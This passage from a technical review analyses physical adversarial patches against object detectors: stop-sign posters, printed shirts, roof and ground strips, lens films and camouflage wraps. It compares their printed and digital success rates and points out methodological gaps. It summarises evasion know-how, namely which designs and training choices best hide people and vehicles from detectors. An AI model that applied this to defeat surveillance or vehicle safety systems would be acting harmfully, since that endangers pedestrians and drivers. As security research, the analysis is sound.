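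Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain why the success rate of a patch trained at one position fell from 95% to about 18% when they moved it by a single pixel. The patch may have depended on its exact alignment with the detector's grid. YOLOv3 halves the resolution of its features five times, so a one-pixel shift changes which patch pixels the filters combine at each stage. A 32-pixel shift would restore the alignment, so testing the patch at that distance would show whether alignment is the reason.

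Nobody can place a print that precisely. For the camera in the earlier distance example, one pixel of the detector's input covers about 8 mm at 3 metres.

Training at random positions solved most of this problem, with a success rate of 72.1%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried a window that started at the centre and grew during training. This method reached 68.3%, or 69.2% when the position also varied within each batch, and took just as long to train.

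The success rate depended heavily on patch size. Patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels never reached 50%, while a 100 × 100 pixel patch exceeded 90% under ideal conditions, and larger patches did little better. These figures come from only eight test images, but Saha and colleagues found a similar dependence on size when they tested corner patches on YOLOv2.

To appear 100 pixels wide to the example camera, a poster would have to be 83 cm wide if it were 3 metres away and 2.8 metres wide if it were 10 metres away.

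After their first prints failed, Pavlitskaya and colleagues added random changes of size, brightness, contrast and colour to the training, along with rotations of up to 15°. The average success rate was 56.1% with random placement and 35.8% with the growing window. The 56.1% comes from five runs on COCO photographs, and they describe no test with prints of these patches, although their conclusion presents it as the result of transferring the attack to the real world. The figure is better evidence of how much training for such changes weakens a patch than of how well the patch works in front of a camera. Lee and Kolter did test a printed patch with a webcam, but they reported no success rate.

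### Distance, angle and light in an indoor scene

Schack and colleagues measured several of these limits in their indoor scene of household objects. Besides the on-object patches for YOLOv5 described earlier, they tested a patch trained with Lee and Kolter's method to hide objects from YOLOv3 wherever the patch is placed in the scene.

They measured the off-object patch's range by pasting it digitally at many positions and recording YOLOv3's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch lost its effect when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the racket's box. The camera's frames are 1,280 pixels wide, so if the test kept that resolution, the patch's range was less than a third of the frame's width. This is consistent with Labarbarie and colleagues' finding that feature maps changed most near the patch.

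The limit may be wider for other objects, because the racket was one of the hardest to hide. Schack and colleagues suspect this has to do with the training data, since COCO contains only about 5,000 tennis rackets, compared with about 25,000 bottles and more than 250,000 people. A patch's reach also depends on its size. They tested widths from 10% to 30% of the image, and larger patches suppressed more detections, both in print and digitally.

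The off-object patch worked when turned by up to about 40° around the x or y axis. It failed beyond 20° around the z axis, which appears to be the camera's line of sight, so a poster hanging crooked could lose its effect. The on-object patch tolerated more rotation around the z axis. After it was turned 30° in one direction, YOLOv5's confidence in the cup was only 0.01.

The comparison doesn't show that placement caused the difference, because the two patches came from different training methods and attacked different detectors. Schack and colleagues also measured the off-object patch by mAP over the whole scene and the on-object patch by the detector's confidence in a single object.

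Their lighting tests show that changing an image's brightness digitally doesn't fully reproduce the effects of real lighting. They fixed the camera's exposure and changed the brightness of the lamp. Dimmer light made little difference, but when the image became so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, the off-object patch stopped working and mAP returned to its level without a patch. Digital changes over the same range of brightness didn't disrupt the patch. Overexposure turns light areas of the print the same white, so the pattern disappears. A camera that adjusts its exposure automatically would avoid some of this.

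Coloured light had an even less predictable effect. The print failed under lamp hues between about 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, from blue to magenta. When the researchers shifted the hue of the image digitally, the patch weakened only slightly, and at different hues, between 150° and 200°. This may be because red ink reflects little blue light, so under a blue lamp a red area turns almost black and may become indistinguishable from a dark area next to it. A digital hue shift turns the red area another colour but usually leaves it distinct from its neighbours.

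Schack and colleagues also tried to reproduce coloured light by adjusting the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of an ordinary photograph. YOLOv3's mAP with the patch was 0.4 in the real scene but 0.14 in the digital copy, a gap of about 64%. Part of this gap may come from a poor match, because the small network that chose the adjustments was trained on only 23 photographs and its copies still differed substantially from the real images. Even so, the random colour changes that researchers usually apply during training may not be enough to keep a patch effective under a coloured lamp.

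### Why a patch had no effect from the air

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports the most complete failure of a printed patch. Researchers from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University used Lee and Kolter's method to attack four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had adapted to aerial or satellite images. They fixed a print 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and laid other prints on the ground along its route through the Californian desert. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers found no frame in the videos in which a patch worked as intended.

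This kind of patch attracts false detections to itself and suppresses objects around it, so the roof is an odd place for it. The researchers acknowledge this and chose the roof so that the drone would film the patch against many backgrounds. But in their example frames, the print on the roof caused no false detections either, and the patches on the ground also failed.

The same patches had lowered the detectors' scores in digital tests, though not always by hiding vehicles. The table shows results for 320 × 320 pixel patches on two of the models, with recall averaged over several IoU thresholds.

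| Model adapted to | mAP, untrained patch | mAP, trained patch | Recall, untrained patch | Recall, trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of cars taken from aircraft | 27 | 0 | 38% | 1% |
| Footage from a low-flying drone | 71 | 2 | 76% | 73% |

The trained patch made the first model miss nearly all the cars. On the second, mAP fell sharply but recall barely changed, so the detector still produced boxes for most vehicles but ranked false detections above them. This measure of recall includes boxes with low scores, so a working system might still miss some of those vehicles because their boxes score below its threshold.

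The researchers looked for the cause of the physical failure by ruling out possibilities. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Pasting a patch digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery was not the cause. But a phone photograph of the whole Jeep with several prints attached produced no false detections on the prints. This left scale and lighting as the main suspected causes. The day of filming was bright, with glare on the vehicle and clouds of dust.

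One patch was 160 pixels wide and trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The print was 40 times narrower. If the drone's camera had a 60° field of view and recorded 1,920 pixels across, the print would have been about 17 pixels wide from 120 metres. In a digital test, resizing either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size was enough to cancel the attack.

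All but one of the patches were also trained without random changes. The exception was varied from half to double size during training and did no better, but shrinking from 160 to 17 pixels is far outside that range. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that patches trained at one scale fail when a camera records them at another. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, since these patches were hardly trained for the conditions in which they were tested.

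### Roof patches and patches around a car

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, prepared their patches more carefully, scaling each one during training to roughly its real size in the scene under attack. They attacked a YOLOv3 model adapted to cars photographed from above. One design was a 119 × 84 cm patch for the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car.

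The table below shows how far each patch lowered the detector's objectness score. The digital rows give the average reduction. The printed rows compare average scores in videos with and without the patch, filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up.

| Test | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, random pattern | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Digital, trained pattern | 71.2% | 81.4% |
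| Printed, grey car in sunlight | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Printed, white car in sunlight | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The strips worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in print. Reducing a car's score by 25.2% would often not hide it. A car that normally scores 0.91, as one did in an example frame, would drop to about 0.68, well above a threshold of 0.5.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital comparison on the same street. The strips reduced objectness by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch and 67.43% for two strips, one on either side of the car. The paper also presents the reversal in print as a finding, but its table of printed results cites Du and colleagues and contains the same figures. The two papers therefore provide one set of print results, in which the strips were tested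 on only two parked cars.

Even the digital ranking depends on the measure. Woo and Lee also report mAP, which was 56.22 without patches.

| Placement | Random pattern | Trained pattern | Trained with added weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 4.10 |
| Three strips | 27.28 | 7.46 | 4.93 |
| Two strips | 39.65 | 10.85 | 5.54 |

The roof patch lowers mAP slightly more than the three strips do. Random strips halve mAP even though they are supposed to lie beside the car. Training and testing rotate the patches at random, which may push the strips over the bodywork, so some of their effect could come from covering the car.

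The last column concerns patches that Woo and Lee tried to prepare for the real world by adding artificial rain, snow, fog and changes in lighting to the training images. They concluded that this doesn't help, because objectness fell less than without it. But mAP, which is closer to what a user of the detector would notice, was lower with weather training for all three placements. It was also lower when the test images had artificial weather. So it's still unclear whether weather training helps.

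The total-variation penalty, which encourages smoothness, had a clearer effect. Without it, strips trained with added weather reduced objectness by only 33.18%. The reduction was about 80% with a moderate penalty and 47.19% with a very heavy one. The penalty probably makes a good pattern easier to find. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that it helps optimize the pixels skipped when a patch shrinks, may also apply here.

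### Why visibility can reverse the order

Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to visibility. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view from above, while strips on the ground can shift relative to the car or disappear behind it. In the digital tests, the strips are always complete and in the right place.

The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a camera is 40 metres up a building and a car 1.5 metres tall is parked 10 metres out from the building. If the car's sides are vertical, it hides almost 40 cm of the ground on its far side. A strip 20 cm wide lying against that side would be completely hidden, but the software that pastes the strip onto a photograph draws it in full.

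Narrow strips are also more vulnerable to blur. If blur mixes the outer 5 cm on each side with the road, it affects half the width of a 20 cm strip but only about 12% of the shorter side of the roof patch.

Neither paper tests these explanations. A direct test would record how much of the strips is visible in each frame and check whether the car's score rises as that share falls.

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) also tested patches on and beside aircraft, both digitally and with printed patches and scaled-down aircraft. They tested each patch on the detector it was trained against. The table gives the AP remaining under attack. The starting AP is 100 for the digital tests and is listed in the last column for the printed ones.

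| Detector | On aircraft, digital | On aircraft, printed | Beside aircraft, digital | Beside aircraft, printed | No patch, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 20.7 | 77.1 | 86.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2 | 85.1 | 64.5 | 77.4 | 89.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.6 | 50.3 | 30.3 | 96.8 | 99.6 |

When printed, the patches beside the aircraft lost most of their effect on all three detectors. On Faster R-CNN, patches on and beside the aircraft were almost equally effective digitally, but in print only the patch on the aircraft still made a large difference. On YOLOv3, however, the patch on the aircraft lost even more of its effect and ended up weaker than the one beside it. A patch beside a model aircraft is easy to keep in view, so visibility can't fully explain these results. Distance from the target probably matters too.

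### Filling the background

When distance and partial visibility weaken an off-object patch, an attacker can surround the object with the pattern instead. Lian and colleagues did this by cutting the outline of an aircraft out of the patch during training, then placing the model aircraft on the finished print. AP fell to 26.4 on Faster R-CNN and 1.4 on YOLOv3, far below the results for a patch to one side. The pattern doesn't cover the aircraft, but it replaces the plain ground that normally makes the outline easy to find. The results don't include a random background of the same shape, which could have shown how much of the effect comes from losing that contrast.

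Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) included such a control in the digital tests for *Attack Anything*. They kept the pixels of the labelled objects in COCO photographs and replaced everything else with one universal pattern.

| Detector | mAP, original background | mAP, random noise | mAP, trained background |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 36.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 56.8 | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| YOLOv5x | 68.9 | 59.3 | 26.1 |

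Noise lowers each detector's performance by about 9 or 10 points, and the trained pattern lowers it by a further 21 to 33, so most of the damage comes from training. The objects still detected were mostly those among other objects, such as people inside a bus or items scattered across a table. These objects border other untouched objects, so less of the pattern lies next to them. The researchers also displayed their patterns on an LED screen and filmed objects in front of it. They usually used a bottle of cola because it is easier to control than a person or a vehicle.

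*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to people. In simulation, a texture across the whole scene lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 points, or by 35 points with the patch defence ObjectSeeker. On a 70-inch monitor, the attack prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

This attack is much easier with a monitor than it would be in a street, because the monitor needs no printing and lights its own pattern. But the monitor is about 155 cm wide, so it would fill the view of a camera with a 60° lens only within about 1.3 metres. To fill that view behind a pedestrian 10 metres from the camera, an attacker would need a display at least 11.5 metres wide.

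### Putting the patch on the lens

A patch on the camera avoids the position problem because it stays in the same part of every image, wherever the objects are. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) printed eight blurred, coloured ovals on transparent film and stuck the film to a webcam lens. The attacker needs access to the camera, for instance before it is sold. The ovals can also tint the target's pixels, so this is not strictly an off-object attack.

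Each pixel of the resulting image is a blend:

(1 − α) × scene + α × colour of the oval

In the digital tests, α was at most 0.4 at the centre of an oval and fell towards its edge. Training adjusted the position, size, shape and colour of the ovals to lower YOLOv5's score for stop signs and the overlap of its boxes with the signs. The loss also penalized changes in the scores of other objects.

For the physical test, the webcam filmed driving videos on a computer screen. The table shows the share of objects that YOLOv5 missed at a threshold of 0.4.

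| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals already hid about a fifth of the stop signs, so the trained pattern accounts for roughly half of the 42.27%. A plain coloured film hid far more signs, but it also hid most other objects, which would make the tampering easier to notice. The trained ovals affected other objects hardly more than random ones did. The physical result was close to the digital one, in which AP for stop signs dropped by 42.47 points, although the two measures differ. The physical test also used a screen in a laboratory, without the glare and changing light of a real road.

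## Tests with printed patches on signs, people and vehicles

Patches placed beside an object lost much of their effect in most printed tests. Patches placed on the object have worked better, although an early test with altered stop signs found no effect.

### Stop signs that detectors still found

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photographs and videos of stop signs that another team had altered to fool image classifiers. Some signs carried a poster resembling a faded stop sign, and others had stickers in a few places. Both detectors found the sign in every photograph. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, though Lu and colleagues didn't run a significance test because they thought the result was clear enough without one. The size of the sign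 affected detection more than the pattern did. YOLO began to miss signs as they shrank in the image, and it did better on higher-resolution video.

The classifiers had received 32 × 32 pixel images, which Lu and colleagues believe showed little but the sign. Close cropping and resizing make signs 5 and 15 metres away fill the same image, so distance hardly changes how the pattern appears in it. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern's position and size within them vary.

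Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, but they did not rule one out. The signs they tested had been optimized only against classifiers, so the test measured how well an attack transfers from a classifier to a detector. Transferring an attack is harder than fooling the network it was optimized against.

### Stop signs trained against YOLOv2

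Eykholt and colleagues, a team that included several makers of the earlier signs, then trained new patterns against YOLOv2 itself. They tested a poster that covers the whole sign and two printed bars stuck near the top and bottom of a real sign. Each video began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign was completely out of the picture. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in training. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

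| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The stickers did especially badly when the camera came close and part of the sign left the frame. Once a sticker was out of view, much of what remained was ordinary red sign and white lettering, and YOLOv2 often detected the sign again. With the poster, any part still in view carries some of the pattern.

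Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also weakened the attack, because the camera then lost the finer details of the pattern.

YOLOv2 reported any sign with a score above 0.1, while the Faster R-CNN software has a default threshold of 0.8. The YOLOv2 results are more impressive because the pattern had to push the sign's score down to 0.1 or lower. At a threshold of 0.8, Faster R-CNN may still have given the sign a fairly high score in many of the frames counted as misses.

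The results include no unaltered sign for comparison, and a detector might also have missed a normal sign in the frames where the sign is far away or partly out of view. The frame totals differ between the detectors by up to 19, although the paper describes the videos as the same. This difference is too small to change the main findings that a printed pattern trained on YOLOv2 hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 most of the time, and that the effect on Faster R-CNN depended much more on the setting.

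A sign is easier to hide than a person because the poster covers the sign's entire face, whereas a patch on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible.

### Posters held by people

Thys and colleagues filmed people with a printed patch but gave no success rate. Wu and colleagues cited this gap as one reason for their own study, in which they printed ten posters and photographed a person holding each one at 15 locations. At each location they took four photographs per poster, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. In total they took 600 photographs with a poster and 30 without.

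The researchers counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, a partial success if it drew a box covering less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. For YOLOv2, they included boxes with a raw score above zero. For the other detectors, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on ordinary COCO photographs. This is fairer than using one threshold for all detectors.

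The optimized posters lowered both AP and the rate of successful detections, and the YOLOv2 poster lowered AP the most. The controls were a white poster, the Seurat painting and the YOLOv2 poster held upside-down. The upside-down poster has the same colours and texture as the upright one but worked poorly as an attack, so the detector evidently responds to particular shapes in a particular orientation.

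FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, was the easiest detector to fool, although Wu and colleagues had never trained against it. They suggest that FCOS is vulnerable because it estimates how central each point is within an object, and a poster held in front of the body covers the centre. But control posters covering the same area did not fool it, so the pattern must also matter. The Faster R-CNN model with a feature pyramid was the most robust detector in the test, and FCOS uses the same kind of backbone, so the difference between them probably comes from the parts of the detector that follow the backbone.

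### Printed clothing

For the clothing test, Wu and colleagues printed patterns on eight shirts. Four carried the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, with or without mirrored copies that filled the rest of the shirt. They photographed a person in each shirt at ten locations, from the front and back at two distances. They took 360 photographs in total, including those of ordinary clothes.

Sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about 50% of cases. Smaller versions of the pattern were less effective, but covering the shirt with copies did not reduce its effectiveness. Average precision (AP) fell more than the success rate alone would explain, because the detector often drew several fragmented boxes around people it still detected.

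The shirts transferred poorly to other detectors. FCOS was quite robust to them, although posters had fooled it easily. Wu and colleagues think this may be because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the training photographs than a poster does. Alternatively, folds may weaken the pattern so that it still affects YOLOv2 but not detectors it wasn't trained on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

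Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, treated the movement of the cloth as the main problem. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a person moving around in it, and tracked up to 128 corners of the squares from frame to frame. From these they calculated how every other point on the shirt moves, using a thin-plate spline, a formula for bending a flat sheet:

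shift of a point = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

The point has coordinates x and y, and rᵢ is its distance from tracked corner i. One such formula gives the horizontal shift and another gives the vertical shift. The first three terms can only move, turn, stretch or slant the pattern as a whole, while the sum adds a local bend around each corner.

Without the sum, the formula can't describe a fold that moves only the middle of three points in a row. Suppose the points lie at x = 0, 10 and 20, and the fold moves the middle one by 4 pixels along the row. Without the sum, the shift is a₀ + a₁x. Because the points at 0 and 20 stay still, a₀ and a₁ must both be zero, so the formula doesn't move the middle point either. Ordinary random rotations and changes of size have the same limitation, so they never produce a folded pattern for the detector during training.

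Xu and colleagues also printed a chart of colours on a shirt and fitted a formula to predict how each digital colour would print, instead of using a non-printability score. They attacked YOLOv2 by lowering the highest person score, and Faster R-CNN by pushing all the boxes towards the "background" class in the second stage.

They then filmed 24 new videos with a phone. Each showed two or three people walking, one of them in the printed T-shirt. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, at a detection threshold of 0.7. "Digital" means they added the pattern to the video by computer.

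| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The printed shirt's success rate was 75% to 77% of the digital rate in five of the six comparisons and 64% in the sixth. Printing therefore reduced the success of good and poor patterns by a similar proportion. The cloth model's advantage was already present in the digital test.

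Most of the shortfall in Thys and colleagues' method did not come from the printed fabric, because the method's digital success rate was only 24%. Xu and colleagues present its low score as evidence that a patch designed for cardboard fails on a moving shirt. But they had retrained the patch on their own videos at a different size, and there is no success rate for the original cardboard version to compare it with.

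The two clothing studies got opposite results from simulating folds. Thin-plate splines raised success by 20 points or more on Xu and colleagues' printed shirts, but made Wu and colleagues' patterns weaker. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues used folds measured on a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues generated random crumpling, which may include many shapes that a worn shirt never takes and so make training harder for no benefit. Xu and colleagues also had a much narrower task, since they trained on videos from four scenes and Wu and colleagues trained on 10,000 varied photographs. Still, Xu and colleagues' shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 59% of frames with people and places not seen in training.

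Setting, viewing angle, distance and pose mattered more. The YOLOv2 shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It worked well at angles of up to 20° and distances of up to 4 metres, but success fell sharply at 30°, where part of the pattern was out of view. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not record the pattern clearly. In separate tests at 1 to 2 metres, the shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when crouching and 32% when sitting, which hides more of the pattern.

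Patterns trained on one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of digital tests. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a shirt pattern against both at once. Giving the detectors equal weight produced digital success rates of 60% on YOLOv2 but only 32% on Faster R-CNN. When training gave more weight to whichever detector was currently harder to fool, the rates were 53% and 47%.

Because patches work only from a limited range of angles, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) covered whole garments with a pattern that works wherever the cloth is cut. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, they report that T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from this cloth fooled person detectors from several directions.

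### From the file to the camera

Wu and colleagues considered three explanations for why printed patches are weaker than digital ones. The camera might blur or compress the pattern, the artificial edges of a pasted patch might help the digital attack, or a large print might differ in colour and texture from the file.

To test cheaply whether moving cloth or large-format printing caused most of the loss in effectiveness, the researchers made "paper dolls", which involve neither. They printed 20 COCO photographs on paper, laid small printed patches over the people in them, and photographed the result. If either factor were the main cause, the patches should have worked almost as well on the dolls as in the digital test. They worked only slightly better than the full-size posters.

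Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the imaging process (the camera's pixels, its automatic corrections and image compression). The experiment makes large-format printing an unlikely cause. But the dolls were also printed, so attributing the loss to imaging rather than printing depends on the judgement that the small prints were faithful copies.

Shrestha and colleagues found that a printer can change colours considerably. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can just about notice a difference of 1. The average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. Wu and colleagues used a different printer, but this result is a reason not to judge a print's accuracy by whether it looks good.

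They then trained two patches for vehicle roofs with identical settings except for the available colours. One patch could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours, and the other could use only colours that the printer had produced. They trained each patch three times and tested it digitally on overhead images of vehicles. The table gives the average share of previously detected vehicles that each detector missed, and the result for an ordinary printed design of the same size.

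| Detector | Ordinary design | Trained, digital colours | Trained, printer's colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Restricting the patch to printable colours reduced its effect by less than two percentage points on every detector. Neither patch had much effect, though, and the ordinary design alone caused more than half of the misses on every detector except Faster R-CNN. The training targeted only RetinaNet among these detectors, along with a model that labels every pixel, so the other rows show how well the attack transfers to detectors it wasn't trained on.

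The digital comparison also favours the patch with digital colours, because it keeps colours that the printer would have changed. At least half of that patch's colours were 8 or more units from anything the printer could produce. A fair test of the method would require printing both patches, but Shrestha and colleagues printed only the one with the printer's colours.

They stuck that patch onto two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each model with and without it, at distances scaled to match a drone's view. In the 21 pairs within the range of simulated altitudes, RetinaNet found the vehicle every time, with or without the patch. Zero successes don't prove that the true success rate is zero. The highest rate p that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level satisfies

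(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

which gives p = 13.3%. If the patch worked in 5.1% of cases, as it did in the digital test on RetinaNet, an experiment with 21 independent trials would still produce no successes about a third of the time.

The 13.3% limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses and photographs from the same pose are not independent trials. Counting each pose as one trial, the formula gives a limit of about 35%. The patch also succeeded once outside the planned range, at the closest distance, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. The experiment is therefore too small to measure how much printing weakens this patch.

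### Recent tests on pedestrians

Some newer tests are more controlled but use short distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested 24 × 24 cm prints at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at three angles, with 20 trials per combination (180 in total). It reports high success rates, which were highest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. The rates fell at 30° to either side but remained acceptable by the paper's standard.

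If the patch succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Small differences between distances or angles could therefore be due to chance. The trials also cover only distances much shorter than those in surveillance. With the example camera used earlier, a 24 cm patch is about 58 pixels wide in the detector's input at 1.5 metres but less than 9 pixels wide at 10 metres. Neither these trials nor the paper's digital tests include a control patch.

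*DisPatch* tested an older design, Thys and colleagues' patch, in more varied light. Its researchers printed the patch at 30 × 30 cm, attached it to a person and filmed the person indoors, in outdoor light and in outdoor shade. They selected 600 frames to test YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with and without defences. They set a strict confidence threshold of 0.9 because everyone in the footage is clearly visible, so a detector should be very confident. That threshold suits a comparison between defences, but the resulting attack rates can't be compared with those from the T-shirt study, which used a threshold of 0.7.

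Most of these tests keep the camera or the person within a small area. Cao and colleagues instead filmed from a car as it approached a pedestrian with an A4 printed patch.

### A camouflaged car

Tests on full-size vehicles are rarer because covering a car is expensive. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with an adversarial pattern. They took 394 images of the car before and after wrapping it, from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop. The table gives the share of images in which each detector missed the car, at a threshold of 0.25.

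| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR (a transformer) | 0% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

The pattern had a clear effect on YOLOv5 and probably some effect on YOLOv8. The other changes in miss rate are harder to interpret because the two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, with different light and camera positions. SSD and Faster R-CNN found the camouflaged car more often than the plain one, and the camouflage is unlikely to have helped them. If differences between the photographs can lower the miss rate by three points, they could also raise it by as much, which would explain the results on YOLO11 and RT-DETR.

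Di and colleagues also compared the real car with a computer simulation and a scale model. Each cell lists the miss rate without the camouflage, then with it.

| Test | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78% → 59.50% | 29.20% → 63.20% | 13.09% → 63.27% |
| Scale model | 31.56% → 19.84% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 32.78% → 62.78% |
| Real car | 3.87% → 17.00% | 4.66% → 10.50% | 0% → 2.50% |

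The steady weakening they describe from simulation to scale model to real car holds for YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, but YOLOv5 detected the scale model more easily with the camouflage than without it. The plain car was also much easier to detect in the real photographs than in the simulation. If a detector almost never misses the plain car, the camouflage probably has to lower its confidence further to cause a miss. This may have weakened the camouflage's effect on the real car, in addition to any loss from printing and daylight.

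The pattern was at a disadvantage because its designers had optimized it against YOLOv3 for a different car. To fit it to the Peugeot, Di and colleagues rescaled it separately for each part of the body, blended the seams and used a neural network to enlarge it from the size of a 1:24 model. They also had to leave the windows, wheels and lights uncovered. The result is good evidence that a pattern can lose most of its effectiveness when applied to a real car, but it doesn't show how well a pattern designed for that car and detector could work.

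A further 200 photographs, taken between late afternoon and twilight, gave lower miss rates for the camouflaged car: 7.6% for YOLOv5, 0.5% for Faster R-CNN and 0% for SSD. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light hides the fine detail of the pattern. This is plausible but can't fully explain the 0.5% rate, because Faster R-CNN missed even the plain car in 13.6% of the daytime photographs. The evening photographs were evidently easier for other reasons too, and the study reports no evening results for the plain car.

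The camouflage seemed to work better from a drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard and Faster R-CNN labelled it a bottle, so both detectors mislabelled the car instead of overlooking it. A camera directly above records mostly the roof, which the pattern covers completely, and hardly any of the wheels. However, there were only 26 such images, and Di and colleagues give examples from them, not a miss rate.

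### Comparing the results

The table below brings together the printed tests with definite numbers. "Threshold" is the score a box needs to count as a detection.

| Study | Detector | Object and print | Setting | Unit counted | Threshold | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Stop sign, full poster | Indoors / outdoors | Video frames | 0.1 | 85.6% / 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | The same poster | Indoors / outdoors | Video frames | 0.8 | 85.9% / 40.2% |
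| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Person, T-shirt | Indoors and outdoors | Video frames | 0.7 | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Person, T-shirt | Indoors and outdoors | Video frames | 0.7 | 47% |
| Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Person, sweatshirt | Ten locations | Photographs | Raw score of 0 | About 50% |
| Di and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Car, full wrap | Outdoors, daytime | Photographs | 0.25 | 17% (plain car 3.87%) |
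| Di and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Car, full wrap | Outdoors, daytime | Photographs | 0.25 | 10.4% (plain car 13.6%) |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet | Model vehicle, decal | Scaled drone view | Pairs of photographs | 0.5 | 0 of 21 |

The attacks can't be ranked by these percentages. The stop-sign poster covers its whole target and the camouflage covers most of a car, while a T-shirt leaves much of the person visible. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 236 frames of one approach to a sign provide less independent evidence than 236 photographs from different places. Eykholt and colleagues' two rows are not a fair comparison of YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, because the thresholds differ and they trained the poster only on YOLOv2. Xu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they used the same threshold for both detectors and trained a pattern for each.

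## From missed frames to missed objects in tracking and driving

Most of the success rates reported so far count frames or photographs, but a car doesn't act on single frames. Eykholt and colleagues' poster hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames, yet a car that detected the sign in a few of the remaining frames, early enough to brake, would still stop. Whether the car stops depends on when the misses occur and how the software combines frames.

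### One miss rate, several outcomes

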